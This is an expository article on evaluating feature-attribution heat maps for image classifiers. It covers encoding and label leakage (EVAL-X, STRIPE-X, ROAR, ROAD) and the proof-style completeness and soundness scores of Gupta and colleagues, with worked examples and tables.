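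On MNIST, L2X's own classifier was 96.0% accurate on the single pixels L2X selected, but EVAL-X was only 11.4% accurate on them, which is close to guessing. For INVASE, another jointly trained method, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues' alternative, REAL-X, trains its selector with a classifier that has learned from random masks, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. On chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods and put REAL-X first almost every time.

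Small differences under EVAL-X deserve some caution. The random masks used to train it keep each of 784 pixels with probability one half, so they almost never leave just one visible, and the network has to extrapolate when it evaluates L2X's one-pixel masks. However, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate networks trained on individual feature subsets and found similar results. The conclusion about L2X is hardly in doubt anyway, because one pixel cannot identify a digit.

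Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an exact definition of the problem. An explanation selects a set of features v, and those features have the values a. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

P(y | the features v have the values a, and the explanation selected v) ≠ P(y | the features v have the values a)

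In the boat example, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is ½. If the two sides are always equal, the explanation's choice of features adds no information beyond the features' values.

The definition also covers a less obvious case. Suppose a, b and c are fair coins that each show 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, it copies b with probability 0.9. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but it never shows c. Then

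P(y = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

P(y = 1 | a = 1, and the explanation selected a) = 0.9

The explanation encodes because the choice of coin reveals c. Unlike the sea and sky, the selected coin is real evidence, but the explanation leaves out the feature that made the coin relevant. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, can mean that a heart scan is the best guide to a chest-pain patient's risk of death, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more informative. An explanation that highlights the scan or the X-ray but never the troponin level does not show why that image mattered.

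ROAR misses this kind of encoding completely. When c is 1, hiding a leaves b and c, which together reveal nothing about the label. Accuracy falls to guessing, so the explanation receives the best possible ROAR score. EVAL-X does better, but not perfectly. Puli and colleagues score it by the average logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so 0 is perfect and guessing between two equally likely labels gives −0.69. For the coins:

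| Explanation | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|
| Shows c and the coin it points to | −0.33 |
| Shows only the coin that c points to (encoding) | −0.44 |
| Always shows c alone | −0.69 |

The explanation that EVAL-X scores highest overall doesn't encode, and Puli and colleagues prove that this is always true. They call this property weak detection. But if an explanation may show only one coin, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation above one that always shows c. EVAL-X is therefore not a strong detector, which would rank every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

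Their own score, STRIPE-X, is a strong detector. It starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(selection; label | values shown)

The mutual information is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. It is about 0.10 for the explanation that shows only one of a and b. The score drops from −0.44 to about −2.48, below −0.69, with α = 20, the value that Puli and colleagues use.

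The three scores were tested on images made of four patches. A colour patch determined whether the label, "dog" or "cat", came from the upper or the lower animal photograph. Higher values are better in every column.

| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
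| A patch whose position signals the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best fits the prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant animal without the colour | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best one. EVAL-X correctly gives a position code no value, but it rates the other two encoding explanations above the one that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X ranks all three lowest. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image. In Jethani and colleagues' own experiments, which allowed more features, REAL-X had always included the controlling feature.

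Users may not want strong detection, though. In the coin example, it requires scoring c alone, which reveals nothing about the label, above the coin that usually determines the label. Many people would find the coin a more useful explanation, provided they knew that something was missing. STRIPE-X also depends on learned estimates of several probabilities, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can make its ranking wrong. They chose α = 20 because it separated the known cases in their experiments.

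Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations from a language model, Llama 3. Each film review contained two adjectives, one about the reviewer's day and one about the film, followed by a sentence that indicated whether to swap them. They asked the model for the sentiment and for all the words on which the selection depended. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

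None of these scores measures what a particular network used. As Puli and colleagues note, a researcher can apply them to a network by replacing the true labels with the network's outputs, but the result only shows which features predict those outputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), for example, describes a method that highlights words in a film review according to how strongly they are associated with the network's predicted label, using no other information about the network. The method's explanations reached an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7% with only ten word fragments. The highlighted words may well be good evidence of the sentiment, but the method would highlight the same words for any other network that gave the same label.

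### Changing the infill

If the conspicuous gray hole causes the trouble, a less conspicuous infill should help with both leakage and distribution shift. Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each hidden pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the mask hard to recover from the finished image. They found that with this infill, skipping retraining changed the results little and saved up to 99% of the computation. The ranking of attribution methods also depended less on whether the most important or the least important pixels were hidden first.

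The correction cannot be perfect because, as Rong and colleagues acknowledge, if the mask and the altered image both depend on the class, they must share at least that information. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) says the infill effectively removes the mask's information, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to the blurriness of the heat map. A likely reason is that the scattered pixels hidden by a sharp heat map are much easier to reconstruct from their surroundings than the solid regions hidden by a blurry one. The shape of the mask would then affect the score even if it revealed nothing about the class.

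Gupta and colleagues tried filling the hidden area with pixels from other photographs. On CIFAR-10, the retention curves looked much the same as with gray, including those for the second most likely label, although the probabilities were somewhat lower. Masks for labels other than the most likely one therefore did not depend on gray in particular. A generative model can produce a more natural infill, but it can also restore the evidence the mask was supposed to hide, as it did in Bharti and colleagues' experiment with smiles.

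F-Fidelity, which Xu Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines several of these ideas. It fine-tunes the original network on randomly masked inputs, which makes masked images familiar to the network without using masks that encode the answer. During the test, it hides only a random part of the features that the heat map selects, which keeps the test images similar to those used in fine-tuning. This addresses leakage and distribution shift together more directly than ROAR or a change of infill does. But fine-tuning alters the network, and a network trained to handle missing pixels may rely on different features from the original network, whose answer needed explaining.

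## How is soundness defined when a heat map is treated as a proof?

Gupta and colleagues measure proof-style completeness and soundness by using an attribution method to produce a heat map for each possible label. They then compare each map's retention score with the probability that the network gave that label on the whole image.

### Statement, proof and verdict

Each part of a logical proof has a counterpart:

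| In logic | For heat maps |
|---|---|
| Statement | The network f gives the input x the label a |
| Truth value | f(x, a), the probability of a on the whole input |
| Proof | The heat map m that the method returns for f, x and a |
| Verdict on the proof | g(x, a, m), the area under the retention curve |

Truth comes in degrees here, so a statement with a probability of 0.67 is about two-thirds true. When the other pixels are filled with gray, g is the probability of a, averaged over every number of kept pixels.

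Completeness means that g is large whenever f is large, and soundness that g is small whenever f is small. For two constants α and β, both at most 1, a method is α-complete and β-sound on a given input and label if

g ≥ α × f  (completeness)

g ≤ f / β  (soundness)

If f is 0.20, α is 0.8 and β is 0.5, then g has to lie between 0.16 and 0.40. If both constants are 1, g has to equal f. A score far above f counts against the method here, unlike in an ordinary retention test, where a higher score is always better.

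To grade a particular heat map, Gupta and colleagues turn the two inequalities into scores:

α(x, a) = the smaller of 1 and max(g, ε₁) / f

β(x, a) = the smaller of 1 and max(f, ε₂) / g

Because of the cap at 1, exceeding a bound does not raise a map's score any further. The small thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ limit the influence of labels with tiny probabilities. A method's overall completeness is the lowest α(x, a) across an image's labels, averaged over many images, and its overall soundness is calculated the same way from β(x, a). A single badly handled label therefore determines its image's score, although one such image has little effect on the average.

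Because of these worst-case scores, a method must return a map for every label, or at least for every label with a non-negligible probability. Unsoundness can only show up clearly on labels that the network considers unlikely. Since g is an average of probabilities, it cannot exceed 1, so β(x, a) cannot be lower than f(x, a). If a network's top label is "bird", with a probability of 99%, any heat map for "bird" has a soundness of at least 0.99, even a random one.

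Soundness for heat maps is only loosely analogous to soundness in logic. In a sound proof system, nobody can find a valid proof of a false statement. The definition for heat maps covers only the maps that one particular method returns. The mask that made a CIFAR-10 bird look like a frog exists whichever method is used, and it scores highly on the retention test whoever presents it, but a method that never returns such masks still counts as sound. Someone who receives a heat map without knowing which method produced it therefore cannot rely on the method's soundness score.

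### The desk and the desktop computer

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the scores with the ImageNet photograph that the network labels "desk" with probability 0.67 and "desktop computer" with probability 0.13. They consider only these two labels and set both thresholds to zero. Methods A and B are versions of their own mask-optimising method. A uses a total-variation penalty of 0.01 and B uses 0.001, so A's masks are smoother. Method C, by Phang, Park and Geras (2020), finds a mask for the top label and uses it for all the others.

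| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| g for "desk" (f = 0.67) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Completeness for "desk" | 0.97 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Soundness for "desk" | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| g for "desktop computer" (f = 0.13) | 0.15 | 0.29 | about 0.08 |
| Completeness for "desktop computer" | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Soundness for "desktop computer" | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |
| **Worst-case completeness** | 0.97 | 1 | 0.58 |
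| **Worst-case soundness** | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

For method A, the completeness score for "desk" is 0.65 / 0.67, or about 0.97. The soundness score for the same map would be 0.67 / 0.65, which is more than 1, so the cap applies. (Some of the published ratios differ slightly from what the rounded probabilities give.)

Method B's maps have the highest retention scores for both labels, so it ranks first on completeness and would also rank first on an ordinary retention test. But its map for "desktop computer" makes the network, on average, more than twice as confident in that label as the full photograph does. Its soundness for that label is therefore 0.13 / 0.29, or about 0.45, the lowest of the three methods.

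Method C has perfect soundness because its retention scores are below the network's probabilities for both labels. A map with a retention score of almost zero for every label would also be perfectly sound. Method A comes closest to matching f on both labels. The definition includes no rule for weighing the two scores, but A is clearly the best compromise in this example, since its completeness is 0.03 lower than B's and its soundness is 0.45 higher.

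### Should the retention score match the probability?

Under both scores, g = f is the ideal. The reason is not obvious, because f describes the network's output on one image, while g averages its outputs on thousands of partly gray images.

If a network gives a label no probability until a share t of the pixels is visible, and the full probability f from then on, then g = (1 − t) × f and the completeness score is 1 − t. If the object is small and 5% of the pixels are enough, the score is 0.95. If it takes 40%, the score is 0.60, even if no other ranking of the pixels could do better. Completeness thus partly measures how compact the evidence in an image is. That matters little when researchers compare methods on the same images, but it makes an absolute score such as 0.60 hard to interpret.

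Averaging can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose f is 0.13 and a map gives the label a probability of 0.26 for half of the mask sizes and close to zero for the other half. Then g is 0.13 and both scores are 1, even though the probability is too high at half of the sizes and too low at the rest.

Gupta and colleagues chose the average because it compares all methods at the same numbers of visible pixels and avoids an arbitrary cut-off. Their definitions allow other choices, and in one supplementary experiment on CIFAR-10 they keep only 20% to 60% of the pixels. In the example above, this range would change the completeness scores from 0.95 to 1 and from 0.60 to 0.50.

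A more serious difficulty concerns the upper bound. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so hiding the evidence for one label raises the probability of the others. In the desk photograph, suppose that a mask hides the desk so well that the probability of "desk" drops to practically zero, and that the logits of all other labels stay exactly as they were. The probability of "desktop computer" then rises from 0.13 to

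0.13 / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.39

In this calculation, the network responds to the visible computer just as it did before, and only the competing label has gone. Method B's retention score of 0.29 could have arisen this way, without any artifact or code.

*Don't be fooled*, the paper on label leakage, gives a good reason to call such a map unsound. In its example, a model puts a patient's chance of returning to hospital at 55%, based on a discharge summary stating that the patient "denies chest pain". A heat map for readmission gives the word "denies" a low score because the word counts against that label. Hiding the word makes the chance appear to be 80%. Every word still visible is real evidence from the summary, but the selection is misleading. *Don't be fooled* also proves that maps made for the predicted label can have this effect, not only maps for labels that the network rejects.

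The statement to be proved is about the whole input, so on that reading a proof should not leave out evidence against the statement. A low soundness score can therefore mean that the mask created evidence or that it hid evidence against the statement, and the score doesn't show which. Comparing logits would help, because in the desk calculation the logit of "desktop computer" doesn't change while its probability triples. Gupta and colleagues allow other functions of the network's output in place of f, but logits can be negative, so the scores would have to use differences instead of ratios.

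*Don't be fooled* instead recommends a single map for each input, chosen so that the visible features reproduce the probabilities of all the labels together. For the desk photograph, a good map would keep "desk" near 0.67 and "desktop computer" near 0.13. It would do well on both proof-style scores. But it could not show which pixels support which label, and that is much of what people want from a separate map for "desktop computer".

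### What the thresholds decide

Because the scores are ratios, a label with a tiny probability can easily become the worst case. The next table shows how the soundness score depends on ε₂. The second label is invented, and the third comes from the frog mask on the CIFAR-10 bird, with f set to its upper limit.

| Label | f | g | No threshold | ε₂ = 0.001 | ε₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Desktop computer", method B | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
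| An unlikely label | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 |
| "Frog" | 0.00001 | 0.71 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

Without a threshold, the unlikely label scores far worse than "desktop computer", although its map raises the probability by only 2 percentage points, compared with 16 for "desktop computer". With ε₂ at 0.1, the order reverses and "desktop computer" scores worse. The frog mask has a low score in every column, but its score is a hundred times higher with the larger threshold than with the smaller one.

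Gupta and colleagues set ε₂ to 0.001 in their main experiments and to 0.1 in the supplementary ones, so soundness scores from the two sets are not comparable. The smaller value equals the probability that a network with 1,000 labels would give each label if it spread its probability evenly. If a composite image contained no useful information and the network responded this way, the map would not lose any soundness at that threshold.

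By contrast, any label with a probability below the completeness threshold, ε₁, automatically has a completeness of 1. At their usual setting of 0.01, a method therefore need not justify labels that the network gives a probability below 1%. These labels still count towards soundness. This seems right, since a method should not have to explain an answer that the network did not give, but it should not be able to produce strong evidence for that answer either.

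### What the gray infill decides

The value of g also depends on how the network responds to gray areas in the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists three choices that affect such tests: what replaces the hidden features, how large the hidden pieces are, and whether the test uses the predicted label or the true one. Scoring every label removes the third choice but leaves the other two.

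For soundness, the infill matters most when it pushes the network towards particular labels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random square patches in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network misclassified a picture of a flatworm whether they hid its most important regions, its least important ones or random ones. Other infills led to similar conclusions.

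In the flatworm example, the probability of "crossword puzzle" is close to zero on the full image, but many of the composites have a grid of holes. A heat map for that label could therefore have a retention score far above f even if its ranking were random. Because the soundness test takes the worst label, this one could decide the score for the whole image. The attribution method would then be blamed for the network's response to holes. Scoring random rankings with the same infill shows how much of the problem is due to the network.

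Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that the severity of the bias is also strongly correlated with the share of features removed. One of their networks correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Since g averages over all mask sizes, it combines outputs with very different amounts of bias.

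Their remedy is a small correction to the network's logits, fitted separately for each share of hidden features so that the corrected outputs on randomly masked inputs agree with the network's original outputs on complete ones. The network stays frozen, so this is less intrusive than retraining. A soundness test could use the corrected outputs, but it would then measure the correction as well as the network. Jain and colleagues avoid the infill by using vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and can leave some of them out. That option isn't available for the convolutional networks used in most of the experiments on soundness.

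The choice of infill can affect both scores. For one setting of their method on CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues obtained a completeness of 0.83 and a soundness of 0.39 with gray infill. With pixels from other photographs as infill, the same maps scored 0.77 and 0.44. These differences are moderate, but as large as some gaps between competing methods.

### A thousand labels

Testing every label takes a lot of computation for methods that search for a mask. Gupta and colleagues run 2,000 optimisation steps per mask and use ten composite images at each step, so the network must process 20,000 images to produce one heat map. Maps for all 1,000 ImageNet labels would require 20 million images for a single photograph, and a test on 1,000 photographs would require 20 billion. A gradient-based map takes only one or a few passes through the network.

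They point out that the extra computation is needed only to design or evaluate a method. In use, the method can return a map for the predicted label alone. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for their main comparison and scored only the two most likely labels in the supplementary experiments.

The second shortcut makes the test easier to pass. The minimum over two labels can never be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the result is an upper limit on a method's true worst-case soundness. The true value may well be much lower, because the most striking failures involve labels to which the network assigns almost no probability. Adding a random sample of unlikely labels to the top few would take little extra computation and catch some of these failures.

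### Several true labels

Gupta and colleagues restrict their definitions to networks that choose one label per image, and describe soundness for images with several labels as an open problem. Their examples show why this is hard. Some photographs contain both elephants and zebras, but the network may give "elephant" a very high probability and "zebra" hardly any. Their method returns a separate mask for each animal, while the method by Phang and colleagues returns the same mask, with both animals, for either label. Gupta and colleagues present the separate masks as an advantage, because the zebra mask reveals something about the network that its output on the full photograph does not.

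Yet their soundness score penalises this mask. Suppose that the probability of "zebra" is 0.02 on the full photograph and 0.60 on average in the retention test. Completeness is 1, but soundness is 0.02 / 0.60, or about 0.03. A method that failed to find the zebras would get a higher soundness score. The definition covers only the claim that the network labels this photograph "zebra", and the low score is right for a proof of that claim. The mask is still correct and useful as evidence that the network can recognise the zebras in the photograph.

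Such images are common. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and found that 33.3% have more than one valid label. The desk example may be such an image. An earlier relabelling, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), includes a photograph whose only original label was "monitor" and whose corrected labels include "desk", "desktop computer" and "monitor". If the photograph in the desk example also shows both a desk and a computer, method B scored low partly because it found an object that is there.

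Replacing f with human labels would not solve the problem, because the test would then measure agreement with people instead of with the network. A network that gives each label an independent probability would be a better starting point. It could rate "elephant" and "zebra" at 0.9 each, and a retention score of 0.6 for "zebra" would no longer look excessive. Ordinary softmax classifiers would still have the problem, because their labels compete for a fixed total probability.

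One way to deal with that competition is to measure it directly. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, object that retention and deletion tests don't check whether a map separates one class from a similar one. One of their alternatives starts from a map for "why elephant and not zebra?", removes between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of importance, and averages the difference

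f(zebra) − f(elephant)

A high average means that the removed pixels favoured "elephant". In this test, a rise in "zebra" after the elephants are removed counts in the map's favour. In the proof-style test, the same rise makes a map for "zebra" less sound. The tests disagree because the first measures what separates the two labels, while the second checks whether the network chose "zebra" for the whole photograph.

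## Which methods pass the proof-style soundness test, and why?

In 2022, Gupta and colleagues calculated proof-style scores for five earlier attribution methods and several versions of their own. On a ten-class set of photographs, two methods tied for the highest soundness score, 0.84. One was their own, which searches for a new mask for each label, and the other returns the same mask regardless of the label.

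### Searching for a mask

The method of Gupta and colleagues takes an image x and a label a and looks for a mask M, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (kept). At each step of the search, it lays the kept pixels over a random photograph r from the training data:

composite = M × x + (1 − M) × r

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The search tries to minimise

loss = average of [−log f(composite, a)] + λ₁ × (sum of all values in M) + λ_TV × TV(M)

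The first term is small if the network gives the label a high probability despite the other photograph. A probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. The next term penalises large masks. Without it, keeping the entire photograph would be a good solution for the label the network already prefers.

The last term is the total-variation penalty. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, use a common form of it:

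TV(M) = sum of (differences between horizontal neighbours)² + sum of (differences between vertical neighbours)²

Suppose that M keeps half of the pixels in a 32 by 32 image. The size penalty is the same whichever pixels it keeps, but TV(M) depends on their arrangement. TV(M) is 32 if M keeps the left half, because only 32 pairs of neighbours differ, and 1,984 if the kept pixels form a checkerboard, because every pair differs.

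Upsampling also makes masks smoother. For a 224 by 224 image, the search sets the 3,136 values of a 56 by 56 mask, rather than all 50,176, and enlarges the mask by interpolation. The result cannot contain details much finer than four pixels.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) had introduced both devices in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* to suppress artifacts. Their method looks for the smallest area whose removal sharply lowers the label's probability. Without smoothing, one mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi argued that a simple, regular mask cannot adapt to such quirks of a network.

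Gupta and colleagues wanted a different justification because a pattern that looks like an artifact to a person may still matter to the network. Soundness provided one because it depends only on the network's outputs, not on how natural a mask looks.

### The scores on Imagenette

The main experiment used 1,000 test photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the same ResNet-50 for every method. Among the earlier methods, gradient × input multiplies each pixel's derivative by its value, and iGOS++ uses Integrated Gradients to guide a search for a mask. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) and Phang and colleagues train a second network to produce masks. Two baselines, a random ranking and a centred blob that fades towards the edges, do not use the image.

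| Heat map | Retention score | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| – without upsampling | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| – with a weaker smoothness penalty | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| – with gray infill during the search | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
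| iGOS++ | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random ranking | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Centred blob | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Judging the methods by soundness changes their order considerably. An ordinary retention test would favour the version with the weaker smoothness penalty, but that version scores lower on soundness than a random ranking.

The random ranking has a soundness of 0.69 because pixels chosen at random seldom provide strong evidence for any particular wrong label. The best soundness score is only 0.15 better. For completeness, the best score is 0.84 and the random ranking's is 0.38, a gap three times as large.

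The averages also don't show how serious the failures are. Suppose every wrong label has a probability below the threshold ε₂ of 0.001. A soundness of 0.84 could then mean that the worst wrong label on every image has a retention score of about 0.0012, which is harmless. It could also mean that 16% of the images have a mask as misleading as the CIFAR-10 frog mask and the others have none. Publishing the distribution of scores as well as the mean would show which is the case.

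The low scores for Fong and Vedaldi's method also warrant some caution, because it optimises deletion with a blurred infill, while the test measures retention with a gray one. Gupta and colleagues ran a popular reimplementation of the method that differs slightly from the original.

More surprisingly, masks from a search with gray infill did worse than masks from a search with random photographs, even though the test itself fills hidden areas with gray. Gupta and colleagues suggest that photographs make the search harder, because the kept pixels have to outweigh the content of another image. An easier search may also produce masks too small to rank most of the pixels.

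*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports such an effect with SEAMS, a newer mask-optimising method. With the top 10% of pixels kept, the label's average probability was 79.6% after a search of 50 steps and 73.1% after 500. The longer search produced sparser masks, which leave more pixels tied in the ranking.

### What smoothing costs

On Imagenette, smoothing raises soundness much more than it lowers completeness. Upsampling raises soundness by 0.26 and lowers completeness by 0.02. The stronger total-variation penalty raises soundness by 0.19 and lowers completeness by 0.03.

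Smoothing has a larger downside in the supplementary experiments of Gupta and colleagues. The next table compares masks made without smoothing to the smoothest masks in each experiment, all tested with gray infill.

| Experiment | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164, two most likely labels | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.17 → 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164, two most likely labels | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.75 |
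| ImageNet, ResNet-18, two most likely labels | 0.97 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of all labels, 20% to 60% of pixels kept | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.10 → 0.19 |

Soundness still improves by more than completeness falls in the first three experiments, but completeness falls by about a quarter on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which is a sizable loss.

The last row shows a more serious problem for smoothing. The threshold ε₂ is 0.1 in this experiment and a retention score cannot exceed 1, so the lowest possible soundness is 0.10. Masks without smoothing have that score, and a penalty of 0.01, the same weight as on Imagenette, raises it only to 0.11. This means that for almost every image, the search found a wrong label to which the network gave a probability close to 1 on the masked images. Even the strongest penalty, 0.1, raised the score only to 0.19.

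This row is not directly comparable with the first. It is also stricter because it leaves out the nearly complete images, on which a wrong label's probability drops again. But it suggests that on CIFAR-10, smoothing protects much better against the second most likely label than against all the wrong labels together.

The high soundness on Imagenette may depend partly on the number of labels. When a mask hides the evidence for one label, a CIFAR-10 classifier can move probability to only nine others, while a network with 1,000 labels can distribute it among 999, giving each much less. The Imagenette experiment also used upsampling, unlike the CIFAR-10 experiments.

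How does smoothing improve soundness at all? One reason is that a smooth mask cannot draw fine shapes. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, measured this with a hallucination score:

hallucination score = (edges in the masked image that the original lacks) / (edges in the original)

On 500 ImageNet photographs, masks without smoothing scored extremely high, and smooth masks scored close to zero. One unsmoothed mask created an artificial barn in a photograph that the network had already correctly classified as a barn. Artifacts can therefore inflate completeness for the right label too, so some of the completeness lost through smoothing may have come from artifacts.

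Smooth masks can fail to isolate fine detail. Kolek and colleagues show a photograph of a child playing a harp in which a smooth mask cannot separate the strings from the child. Their alternative, ShearletX, breaks the image down into edges and textures at different scales and directions, and keeps as few of these components as possible instead of masking pixels. They prove that this cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous image. In practice, ShearletX created slightly more artificial edges than smooth masks but far fewer than unsmoothed ones. It has not solved soundness, however, because a mask can also make a wrong label probable without creating edges, by hiding the evidence for the right label.

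### The same mask for every label

Phang and colleagues reach a soundness of 0.84 without trying to justify any wrong label. Their masking network uses the classifier's internal activations to produce a mask. The classifier should recognise the object from the kept pixels, and its prediction should be as uncertain as possible when it is given only the rest. Because users often want an explanation when they don't know the right answer, the masking network never receives a label, so it returns one mask per image.

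Suppose the photograph shows a church. The mask keeps the church, so the network still gives "church" a high probability and "garbage truck" a very low one. As an explanation of "garbage truck", the mask has a tiny retention score and is perfectly sound. The completeness test doesn't catch the problem either, because it leaves out labels with probabilities below 1%. If "church" is the only label above that threshold, the completeness score depends only on the church mask.

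Gupta and colleagues modified their own method to reuse the predicted label's mask for all the other labels. Soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. They call this "cheating", but note that it can be unintentional.

To fix this, they add a second score, which is the worst-case completeness over only the wrong labels, calculated on images whose second most likely label has a probability of at least 1%. A method that searches for a good explanation of each label scores well. The version of their own method that reuses masks scores badly, as does the method of Phang and colleagues.

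The additional check closes only part of the loophole, because labels below 1% still don't count. A method could search properly for each label above 1% and reuse the top label's mask for the rest. It would pass the check and still satisfy soundness trivially on the labels where the most striking failures occur.

Phang and colleagues trained the masking network in this comparison against a pool of 30 saved versions of a classifier that kept learning from masked images. They warn that this approach looks for regions that any classifier might use and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one. A mask can therefore tie for first place on soundness without depending on the label or specifically on the network under test.

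A more direct check compares a method's heat maps for different labels. *There and Back Again* (2020) correlates the maps for the most likely and least likely labels, and *CASE* (2025) measures how much the top 5% of pixels overlap for the two most likely labels. A method that reuses the same mask for every label has a correlation of 1 and an overlap of 100%. These checks need no infill, but they show only that the maps differ, not that the differences are right, so a separate random ranking for each label would pass easily.

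For photographs with several labelled objects, *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) reveals pixels in the order given by one label's attribution map and records the probabilities the network assigns to the other true labels. This would take the network's response into account, but it requires a dataset with several labels per image.

### A blob in the middle

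The centred blob has the same retention score as Gupta and colleagues' method, 0.74, although the blob does not depend on the image. Gupta and colleagues think this is because most of the photographs have the object in the middle. *Corner Cases* (2025) confirms that most ImageNet images do.

To test the explanation, they took a random 180 by 180 corner of each 256 by 256 photograph, enlarged it and repeated the experiment.

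| Heat map (original → corner crops) | Retention score | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 0.74 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| Random ranking | 0.45 → 0.35 | 0.38 → 0.36 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| Centred blob | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.54 |

The blob lost much more completeness and soundness than the other heat maps, so centred objects clearly helped it. Centring is probably not the whole explanation, because the blob's retention score on the corner crops is still 0.62, almost as high as that of Gupta and colleagues' method. The crops don't move objects very far. The centre of the original photograph ends up about 71% of the way across the crop from the chosen corner, and a large object would still cover the middle. The blob also keeps a solid patch of the photograph,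 which a network can recognise more easily than the scattered dots of a random ranking.

Proof-style scores separate the blob from Gupta and colleagues' method more clearly than the retention score does. On the corner crops, the blob scores 0.26 lower than their method on completeness and 0.30 lower on soundness, but 0.02 lower on retention.

### Why smoothness helps a linear classifier

Gupta and colleagues also prove a theorem about a much simpler model, a linear classifier with the labels +1 and −1. It multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i, adds the products and outputs the sign of the total. Hiding a feature sets it to 0, which removes its contribution, w_i x_i. A set of kept features justifies a label if the sum of their contributions has the label's sign.

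Suppose six of ten features contribute +3 each and the other four contribute −2 each. The total is +10, so the classifier outputs +1. Four of the positive features add up to +12 and justify +1, but the four negative features add up to −8 and justify −1. A method that can choose any four features can therefore justify both labels. The same is possible for any input with enough features that count against the classifier's answer.

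If the ten features are put in a random order and a mask may keep only an unbroken run of neighbours, each mask is very smooth in one dimension, since kept features border hidden ones in at most two places. A given run of four justifies −1 only if it contains at least three of the negative features, which has a probability of about 12%. A run of seven can never justify −1, because even with all four negative features its sum is 9 − 8 = +1.

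The theorem generalises this example. Let d be the number of features and y the correct label, which the classifier outputs. The proof in the appendix assumes that:

- x and w both have length 1, and no coordinate of either is larger than 10/√d in absolute value;
- the classifier is right by a margin of at least γ, meaning that y × (w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d) ≥ γ > 0;
- hidden features become 0, and the order of the features is random.

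For any small failure probability δ, two results follow:

- If L is at least a constant times (1/γ²) × log(1/δ), some run of L features justifies y with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If L is at least a constant times (1/γ²) × log(d/δ), no run of L features justifies −y, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

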